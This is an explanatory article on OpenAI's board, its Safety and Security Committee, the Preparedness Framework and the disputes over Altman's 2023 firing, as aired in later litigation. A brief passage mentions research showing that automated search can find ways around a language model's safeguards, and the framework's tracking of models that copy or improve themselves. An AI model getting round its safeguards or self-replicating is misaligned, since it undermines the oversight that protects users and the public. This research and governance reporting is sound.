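# OpenAI's reconstituted board and its Safety and Security Committee, 2024–2025

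## How OpenAI was governed and why its board was replaced

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders set it up as a charity in 2015, and the charity kept control when OpenAI created a business in 2019 to raise money from investors. The charity's directors (the nonprofit board) could therefore dismiss the company's chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman. He was reinstated within five days, and three of the four directors behind the firing soon left. The new board commissioned an outside review of these events. In May 2024 it also created an oversight committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Altman was a member until September 2024, and since then the committee has consisted only of other directors.

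The arrangement changed again on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In the two years between the firing and the restructuring, OpenAI launched many models and rewrote several of its policies. It is hard to tell from outside how much the new directors were involved in those decisions.

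### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI, Inc. is a charity, so it has no shareholders to elect its directors or replace them if profits disappoint, as an ordinary company does. Its founding documents state its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". By artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, to that purpose and to the public as its beneficiary. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, explains that enforcing this duty falls to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets.

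Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, far less than the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing power and staff when it announced the business, then named OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the business. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole investment.

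The warning still appeared four years later in Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), the contract for a holding company whose members included OpenAI employees. The agreement opens with a notice that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to try. A month after the date of the agreement, Altman told Congress that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* It got no seat on the nonprofit's board. Its contract also excluded AGI, so the most valuable thing the business might ever make would have stayed with the nonprofit.

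Fried and Reiter (2026) observe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI has a built-in conflict because it takes money from people who want profit, then lets self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up. The nonprofit board chose its own members, so investors and staff could not vote to remove a director, though they turned out to have other means of doing so.

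### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of 17 November the nonprofit board had six members, whom Fan and Nguyen list in a Harvard law journal article on the affair. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI later called these six the prior board.

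That day Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he then quit the company. OpenAI (2023) gave one reason in its announcement, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered the board's work. It gave no examples.

Some details of Altman's firing emerged in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, over the company's shift to a for-profit business. Sutskever testified that he had weighed concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the directors had made interim chief executive, testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another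 person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, told the court that a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported, and Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released one model without a safety review. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but Musk's claims concerned the for-profit business, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

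The directors had the legal power to carry out the firing, but it did not settle the matter because they had much less control over the people and money the business depended on.

On the Friday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was committed to its partnership with OpenAI and to Murati. On Sunday, after talks about Altman's return had failed, the directors gave Murati's interim post to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).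 Sutskever signed it too, after publicly apologising for his part in the firing. Investors were exploring legal action, and Nadella promised to back Altman at either company.

The signatories also alleged, in the text reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, that the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If a director did say this, it was a disastrous thing to tell employees, but it was not an absurd reading of the charity's purpose. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project if that project comes close to AGI first. A charity can give up its business for the sake of its purpose, but in November 2023 the work would have continued at Microsoft, with no charity overseeing it.

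The two sides agreed on Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers joined the board. D'Angelo was the only member of the prior board to keep a seat. Altman had asked for a seat and been refused, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’* (Confino, 2023). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board by 29 November, when Altman and Taylor set out the final terms to staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Microsoft received a non-voting observer. Taylor and Summers became the Special Committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The board began adding directors in March 2024.

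### From evaluation to release

Before the crisis, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board (DSB). In an October 2023 update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) said that the DSB had to approve decisions by either company to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. The DSB did not decide whether to train a model. GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for its review. OpenAI did not mention any role for the nonprofit board in these approvals.

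In the same update, OpenAI promised a new policy, the Preparedness Framework, that would set out how it measures dangerous capabilities and decides which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December, after the new directors had taken office, but had planned it before their appointment. The framework covers catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defines as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the death of or severe harm to many people.

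The 2023 version covers cyberattacks, persuasion, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself. Staff grade each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, once before adding safeguards and once after. On weapons, a model counts as medium if it gives existing experts meaningful help in making a known threat, and high if it gives such help to anyone who has taken an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI may release a model only if its grade after safeguards is medium or lower, and may develop it further only if that grade is high or lower. OpenAI can therefore still release a model that is dangerous without safeguards if, for example, it refuses harmful requests reliably enough or only trusted customers can use it.

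The release process began with the Preparedness team, technical staff who tested each model before, during and after training and recorded its grades on a scorecard. The team sent a monthly report to management, the nonprofit board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG is a group of OpenAI staff, not a board committee. Management appoints its members after consulting the board, and they review the evidence and advise management. The SAG's chair forwarded each case with a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate made the decision. The directors received the documents and could reverse the decision or order a different course. For each major new model, OpenAI also published a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and safeguards.

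The directors came last in the process, and OpenAI could release a model without any action from them. Management could also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which had no veto. OpenAI added two worked examples to the framework, one about a highly persuasive model and one about a forecast of critical cyber risk, and the directors do not overrule management in either. The board's oversight therefore depended on the reports that reached it. The prior board had just fired a chief executive for a lack of candour, and directors who know a model mainly from staff reports are badly placed to notice what those reports leave out. The framework did at least entitle the board to receive documents without having to ask for them.

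Decisions were made in much the same order afterwards. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) took on oversight of major model releases, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). Under *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI's rewritten policy of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions.

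### Credited, uncredited and absent changes

Outsiders cannot watch the board at work, but they can read launch announcements, system cards, policies, court records and regulators' documents. If the directors changed a launch or a policy, these sources should contain some trace of it. The important question is then who gets credit for the change. Suppose OpenAI plans to release an invented model, Heron, on 1 March, and the SSC has the power to delay it.

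A credited change is one attributed to the board or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) by OpenAI, a director or a regulator, or in a court record. For example, if a director testified that the SSC held back a model called Heron until staff had repeated the biological weapons tests, that delay would count, but a columnist's guess to the same effect would not.

A change is uncredited when the board or the SSC had authority over the matter, but the public explanation attributes the change to someone else, or nobody offers an explanation. Suppose Heron is again three weeks late, and Altman writes that the research team wanted more time for testing. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the SSC insisted on the delay or heard about it afterwards.

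A change counts as absent when there is no public sign of one. For example, it is absent when Heron comes out on 1 March with the safeguards that staff had proposed from the start, even if the system card mentions a review by the SSC.

Reviewing models is the committee's job, but a review counts as a change only if it alters the launch, for example by requiring another week of tests. If the directors approve Heron without conditions, it reaches the public on the same day and with the same safeguards whether they questioned staff for a week and found nothing to object to or only skimmed a summary. The same would have happened with no committee at all. If every review counted as a change, a committee that approved everything unread would score as well as one that had stopped a dangerous launch.

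The test will miss some real influence. Staff who know that directors will read an evaluation may run it more carefully, or drop a weak plan before it reaches anyone senior, and outsiders would see little evidence of either. The lack of a visible change therefore doesn't prove that the committee was idle. Statements crediting the committee with a change can also mislead, because OpenAI benefits when the public believes its directors are vigilant. A claim in a company blog post deserves less weight than the same claim made under oath, because a witness who lies risks a perjury charge.

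## The directors appointed between November 2023 and January 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit board grew from three members in November 2023 to ten in January 2025. Altman was the only company employee among the ten, whereas employees had made up half of the prior board. Most of the new directors had run or advised large organisations. The computer scientist Zico Kolter, who joined in August 2024, was the first of them to have done research on AI safety.

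### Choosing the first three directors

Only the directors who had fired Altman had the legal power to fill the board's seats. They needed candidates Altman would accept, because almost all the staff had threatened to leave unless he returned. On 21 November 2023 Altman consulted three Microsoft executives about candidates by text message: Nadella, the chief technology officer Kevin Scott and the president Brad Smith. The messages became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, and in May 2026 GeekWire published many of the candidates' names.

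One candidate was Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, whom Scott rejected with a "strong, strong no". Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella testified that he had objected to both because they had links to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

By the evening Altman had proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Taylor would also handle the investigation into the firing, according to GeekWire's longer account of the court filings. Smith considered Summers too "mercurial" and warned Altman that his future would be in Summers' hands. Altman replied that he would accept it, adding, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". OpenAI announced that board the same night.

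Altman therefore proposed the people who would supervise him, including both directors who would oversee the inquiry into his conduct. Confino wrote at the time that Altman had secured "a more favorable board". But Altman did not have a free choice. He had wanted a seat and did not get one, and in his complaint to the Microsoft executives he sounds like someone settling for a compromise. The messages also leave out the talks with the prior board, which took place elsewhere.

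Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a charity in which it held no formal role. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. GeekWire called Microsoft's role a "shadow veto". That description fits the cases of Greene and Gordon, neither of whom joined the board, but not that of Summers, who joined despite Smith's objection.

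The 21 November deal was an agreement in principle, as TechCentral's *This is the new OpenAI board* (2023) reported. OpenAI made the three appointments official on 29 November, according to Fortune (2023).

### From three members to ten

Taylor promised staff a board whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy". The expansion took more than three months. Early in 2024, Jessica Lessin asked in The Information where the new board was, while Altman was trying to raise billions of dollars for a venture to develop chips and data centres.

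OpenAI (2024) announced the first additions on 8 March: three outside directors and Altman, whom the WilmerHale review had cleared to rejoin. Sue Desmond-Hellmann is a physician who led the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020 and had earlier run product development at the biotechnology company Genentech. Nicole Seligman is a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony. Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and had previously run the Facebook app.

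Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in the messages of 21 November. GeekWire lists more than a dozen people whom Altman and the Microsoft executives considered besides the first three directors, and she is the only one who later joined the board. This does not prove that Microsoft placed her there, since her election came more than three months after the suggestion and a former head of one of the world's largest charities was an obvious candidate for a charity's board.

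Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the board on 13 June and immediately became a member of the SSC, formed two weeks earlier. He had led the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States, and the military's Cyber Command. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) stressed the need to protect its training computers, customer data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model.

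Kolter, who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board on 8 August. OpenAI (2024) said that he too would sit on the SSC, and he later became its chair. Adebayo Ogunlesi was the last director to join before the October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI (2025) announced his appointment on 14 January. He runs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners and is a senior managing director and board member of the asset manager BlackRock.

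Summers resigned in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Simo, who had become an OpenAI executive, was no longer on the board by May 2026. The other eight were still serving then, according to GeekWire. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the custody bank BNY joined them in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that both joined the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the public benefit corporation.

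| Director | Joined | Background | Committee seats in 2024 | Known business ties | In May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | 29 November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; former chair of Twitter | Special Committee; SSC in its first months | Co-founder of Sierra, which makes AI agents | Serving |
| Larry Summers | 29 November 2023 | Economist; former US Treasury Secretary | Special Committee | None announced | Resigned November 2025 |
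| Adam D'Angelo | Retained from the prior board | Chief executive of Quora | SSC | Quora runs Poe, a chatbot platform | Serving |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 8 March 2024 | Physician; former head of the Gates Foundation; Pfizer director | None announced | None announced | Serving |
| Nicole Seligman | 8 March 2024 | Lawyer; former Sony executive; director of three listed companies | SSC | None announced | Serving |
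| Fidji Simo | 8 March 2024 | Chief executive of Instacart; Shopify director | None announced | Became an OpenAI executive in 2025 | No longer a director |
| Sam Altman | Returned 8 March 2024 | OpenAI's chief executive | SSC until September | Employee; main owner of OpenAI's venture fund in early 2024 | Serving |
| Paul Nakasone | 13 June 2024 | Retired general; former head of the NSA and Cyber Command | SSC | None announced | Serving |
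| Zico Kolter | 8 August 2024 | Machine learning professor | SSC, later as chair | Adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup; chief expert at Bosch | Serving |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 14 January 2025 | Infrastructure investor; former investment banker | Not yet a director | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners; BlackRock director | Serving |

### How much the directors knew about AI safety

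Two members of the prior board had worked on AI safety, if the term includes policy research. Sutskever co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very capable AI systems under human control, and Toner researched AI policy at Georgetown. Both left the board in November 2023. The Nightly's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* noted at the time that people from business and technology had replaced academics and researchers.

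Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk's side that the change in directors had worried her. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she told the jury the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Campbell was hardly a neutral witness, since she left OpenAI after it dissolved her team in late 2024, but the directors' biographies support her on this point. Nadella's testimony helps explain the gap. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors Nadella had suggested came from a safety background, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

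The board therefore had no safety researcher for more than eight months. Nakasone's appointment in June did not fill the gap, because security and safety require different skills. Security keeps spies and thieves out of OpenAI's systems, while safety work tries to stop the models from doing harm, such as helping a customer make a weapon, which a model may still do even if nobody can steal it.

The gap mattered more once the board set up the SSC in May 2024. In its first ten weeks, the committee had to make recommendations on safety, but none of its directors had researched the subject. Any director who could not judge a safety evaluation had to trust the people who ran it, and the technical experts on the committee were employees of OpenAI, the company it was meant to oversee.

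Kolter had the expertise to judge a model's safeguards. He had developed methods for training models whose outputs provably stay the same when an input changes slightly. In 2023 his team showed that a computer can search automatically for ways around the safeguards of a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT. This work is closely related to the assessment of a model's safeguards before release under the Preparedness Framework.

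When OpenAI appointed Ogunlesi in January 2025, it described the board as having depth in AI safety, cybersecurity, economics and several other fields. Kolter was the board's only AI safety researcher. A second, Paul Christiano, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its SSC only in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

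Expertise had not given the prior board much control, however. Toner and McCauley said in depositions that they learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner said she was used to the board not being well informed. Altman said the directors had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed them about the release. Directors from big companies may be better than researchers at getting information out of management, but they would still need someone who could tell whether a safety test was any good.

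### The dispute over independence

The new board had fewer employees among its directors than the old one, so by this simplest measure it was more independent of management. The critics were more concerned with the directors' outlook, their obligations to Altman and their other businesses.

Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* complained that an all-male board of capitalists had replaced "technological idealists". The March 2024 appointments added women but did not address the complaint about business backgrounds. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz counted Altman as "one very solid vote for Sam Altman" and asked who the three newcomers were. The question was reasonable, since they would have to decide whether to keep him. Their public biographies could not answer it, because a career at Sony or Instacart is no guide to how someone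 would vote in a crisis at OpenAI.

Altman's messages from November 2023 are stronger evidence, since they show that he helped choose Taylor and Summers. In the letter to staff that he and Taylor published on his return, Altman also thanked both men for putting their lives on hold during the crisis. This is weak evidence, because he thanked Toner and McCauley in the same letter.

Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, objected to Nakasone's appointment on different grounds. He told the public never to trust OpenAI again and said there was only one reason to put a former NSA director on a board (Roytburg, 2024). He was inferring a motive from Nakasone's old job. OpenAI's own explanation, that it needed help against hackers, is at least as plausible, because the company's most valuable property is stored as files that hackers could copy.

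Four directors had business interests related to OpenAI's work. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents in a market OpenAI also serves, and he was running it while chairing OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). D'Angelo ran Quora, which operates the chatbot platform Poe. Ogunlesi's firm invests in infrastructure, and OpenAI said it wanted his advice on infrastructure. Kolter advised Gray Swan, which specialises in testing and securing AI models, work OpenAI might pay for. OpenAI disclosed Kolter's and Ogunlesi's roles when it appointed them, but did not say how it would handle any dealings with their companies.

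OpenAI's original 2019 safeguard had a weakness because it covered only stakes in OpenAI's own business. A director who invested in infrastructure could own no part of OpenAI and still profit from its decision to build a data centre. None of this shows that a director voted for private gain.

Altman had the most complicated business interests of any director. According to The Information, he was the main owner of OpenAI's venture fund in early 2024, even though the fund carried the company's name. He was also seeking money for a chip venture that would presumably sell chips to OpenAI.

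The independence of directors came up again at the 2026 trial, in testimony by David Schizer, a nonprofit expert hired by Musk's lawyers. He concluded that OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practices in several important areas. Because he relied on facts that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume, and had earned at least $300,000 for his work on the case, his opinion is much more useful as a statement of what a charity's directors should do than as evidence of what OpenAI's directors did.

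OpenAI responded by citing the directors' experience and new rules. Taylor said the March appointments would enable the board to oversee the company's growth and keep it to its mission. The board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy the same day.

### Microsoft's observer

Microsoft had learned of Altman's firing from Murati only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Nadella then signalled that he wanted a bigger role in OpenAI's governance, but left open whether Microsoft would seek its own director (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). The settlement gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its partnership with OpenAI.

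Microsoft lost little power by leaving. The terms of its 2019 investment required OpenAI to get consent from investors who had contributed a majority of the money before changing the structure of its business, merging or dissolving. Microsoft had contributed 85% of that money, so it could block such changes alone, even though, as one of its executives testified, it had "zero voting rights" on the board.

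### The governance measures of March 2024

On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that its board had adopted new corporate governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. The board had also created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and additional committees, including one on mission and strategy. OpenAI credits the board with all of these measures, which changed the company's rules but did not change a model or its launch date.

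Outsiders know much less about how the measures have worked. OpenAI announced the guidelines and the conflict policy but didn't publish the text of either. If the board considered a contract with one of Ogunlesi's firms, outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the policy is strict enough to make him declare his interest and leave the room, or whether he could declare it and still vote.

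A securities filing in late March 2024 recorded that Altman no longer controlled OpenAI's venture fund, an early sign of movement on conflicts of interest. The timing fits the stronger conflicts policy, but the transfer was not credited to that policy, and timing alone does not establish a link.

OpenAI said the Mission and Strategy committee would advance the company's core mission, but named no members. The hotline had a clearer purpose. McCauley testified that the prior board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it, and a hotline could give directors information that did not depend on him. That would work only if reports reached the directors without passing through management first, and OpenAI did not say who would read them.

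## The WilmerHale review of March 2024

OpenAI announced the outcome of WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing in the same post as its new governance measures. The review is the closest thing to an official explanation of why the prior board dismissed him, and the new directors relied on it when they returned him to the board. They cited it again two months later, when two former directors criticised him in public. But OpenAI published only a few paragraphs about the review's findings, and they don't settle why he was dismissed.

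### Three months of interviews and documents

Taylor and Summers, who made up the Special Committee, interviewed "several leading law firms" before choosing WilmerHale, according to a statement by Taylor in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). They retained the firm on 8 December 2023. Two senior partners in its New York office, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, led the work. Sahni, a former federal prosecutor, was about to become the firm's managing partner. The job came at a bad time for WilmerHale. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) recounts that the firm had just coached two university presidents for a congressional hearing on antisemitism, which went so badly that one of them resigned.

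By OpenAI's account, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, that board's advisers, company executives and other witnesses. They examined the management and governance problems that people had raised with the prior board, and others they found themselves. They briefed the Special Committee several times, and OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024, three months after hiring the lawyers.

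The inquiry was substantial, but the people around it were in an awkward position. Altman had proposed both members of the Special Committee, Taylor and Summers, as directors, with Taylor to handle the investigation. He was also running the company again during the review, so the employees the lawyers interviewed were talking about their own boss. Taylor and Summers knew that almost the whole staff had threatened to leave over his removal in November. If the lawyers had concluded that he had to go, the directors would have faced the same revolt again.

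In December 2023, when the investigation had barely begun, former federal prosecutor Simon Gaugush told Bloomberg Law that it felt like "a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. His remark concerns why companies order such reviews and is not evidence of the quality of this one. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, expected the review to help the new directors make credible decisions.

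### What OpenAI published

The Special Committee, WilmerHale's client, released the summary of findings, so each statement in it that "WilmerHale found" something is the committee's description of its own lawyers' conclusions.

The review's main conclusion was that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the firing. This does not assign blame. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misleads them, or they can grow suspicious of an honest one, and OpenAI gave no example that would help a reader decide which had happened. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted on the day of publication that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust or how it led to the dismissal.

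WilmerHale also concluded that the prior board's public statement of 17 November accurately recounted its decision and reasons. In it, the directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. The finding means that they gave their real reason, which counts against claims of a secret motive, but it doesn't establish that their complaint was justified. OpenAI did not disclose whether the lawyers thought Altman had misled anybody.

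The prior board had expected the firing to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company, which makes the directors look more naive than reckless. So if a director did say, as staff alleged, that the company's destruction would be "consistent with the mission", it was probably an improvised answer during the crisis and not part of a plan.

The most quoted finding concerns motive. According to the summary, the decision to fire Altman did not arise from worries about "product safety or security", how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. This finding describes the directors' concerns in November 2023 and does not establish that the products were safe or the finances in order, though Gerut thought it put to rest any speculation that Altman had been "up to something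 nefarious". The list also leaves out what Altman told the board, which was the subject of the prior board's complaint.

WilmerHale's harshest conclusions were about procedure. It found that the prior board had acted on a shortened timetable without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. A fairer process might have led to a different decision, or just as easily to the same decision with better evidence. Being able to show that evidence would have strengthened the board's position when the staff rebelled.

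Finally, WilmerHale found that the prior board had "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The Special Committee recommended endorsing the November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed full confidence in them. OpenAI attributed no recommendation to WilmerHale. The published text shows only that the directors decided to keep Altman after hearing the firm's findings, though people often describe the review as having cleared him.

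### Permitted, required and justified

Suppose a school's governors discover that the head teacher twice told them a fire inspection had taken place when it had not. They could dismiss her, or they could warn her and ask for the certificate next time. Both choices are within their powers, and no rule requires either. A lawyer who reviewed her dismissal could therefore write that the governors had acted within their discretion and that her conduct had not mandated removal. Both statements would be true whether or not the dismissal was wise.

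WilmerHale concluded that the prior board acted within its discretion when it fired Altman, but that his conduct did not require his dismissal. Both conclusions would be true of most disputed firings, because directors may dismiss a chief executive simply for losing their confidence, and conduct that requires dismissal is rare. Gerut read the result as a finding that the board should not have fired Altman, which is more than WilmerHale concluded. A supporter of the prior board could just as easily overread the conclusion about discretion as a vindication.

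The findings about the public statement and about safety are also consistent with this account. If the directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, then their statement about candour was accurate and a dangerous product was not the reason. How much unreliability to tolerate was then a matter of judgment, and other directors might have decided differently.

Boards sometimes keep chief executives who have misled them, particularly ones the business can hardly do without, so WilmerHale could have found that Altman lied and still concluded that his conduct did not mandate removal. The review could reasonably be read as more favourable to him if lying to a board is so serious that it always requires dismissal, but OpenAI did not explain what standard the lawyers used. It also did not publish what Altman had done. An outsider would need to know that, and how much of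 it the directors of a charity ought to tolerate, to judge whether the firing was justified.

### The argument in The Economist

In an article in The Economist on 26 May 2024 about whether AI companies can govern themselves, Toner and McCauley argued that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They also complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to support the review's conclusions and had not released a report to employees or the public. In a podcast interview that week, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

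Taylor and Summers answered in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the two women's claims and pointed out that both had given evidence to the review. They also wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman, and they quoted the published finding in support. Their claim is broader than the finding in two ways. WilmerHale had described the prior board's thinking, but Taylor and Summers drew a conclusion about whether a safety concern could have required his removal. They also widened "product safety or security" to cover safety of every kind. A chief executive who misinforms directors about safety procedures creates a kind of safety concern even if every product on sale is harmless, and Toner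 and McCauley had raised a concern of this kind.

Their evidence that Altman had been forthcoming is also limited, because a director can see that a chief executive answers questions readily but is much less likely to notice what the chief executive never mentions.

### The disputed safety reviews

Outsiders learned much more about the firing through Musk's lawsuit. In July 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about it, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, jurors heard sworn testimony from former directors and executives. Some of it concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft.

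Campbell, the former AGI Readiness employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had evaluated the model (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). If Campbell is right, the two companies' joint process failed on the first model it applied to, which would be a serious lapse in a safety procedure. It is weaker evidence against Altman, because on Campbell's account Microsoft went ahead early.

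Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), she then checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". When a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as quoted in Futurism's *Under Oath*.

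Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, was probably describing the same episode when he contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. OpenAI had announced the model on 6 November 2023, eleven days before Altman's firing. Murati's evidence supports the claim about what Altman told a colleague, but it does not by itself prove that GPT-4 Turbo reached customers without any review. Molo's account is weak evidence on its own, since lawyers' statements are not facts, as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded jurors, according to KTVU.

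Molo asked Schizer, the nonprofit expert, to assume that his version of the facts was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because the safety of AI is a core part of OpenAI's mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. His answer shows why WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety is hard to maintain. The charity's directors had a duty to see that AI was developed safely but had no laboratory of their own, so they could do their job only if management told them the truth about whether a model had passed a review or needed one.

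The launch of ChatGPT is also relevant, although it better illustrates a badly informed board than a dangerous product. Toner and McCauley had learned of it from social media, and a third former director, Shivon Zilis, also said OpenAI had released ChatGPT without first informing the board, according to California Insider's *Musk companion, former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis testifies in OpenAI trial*. Zilis is not a disinterested witness, since she is the mother of four of Musk's children, but Altman had conceded much of this. Toner described the episode as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

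### What the directors said their reasons were

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the firing. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, and that the directors' deliberations began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the directors.

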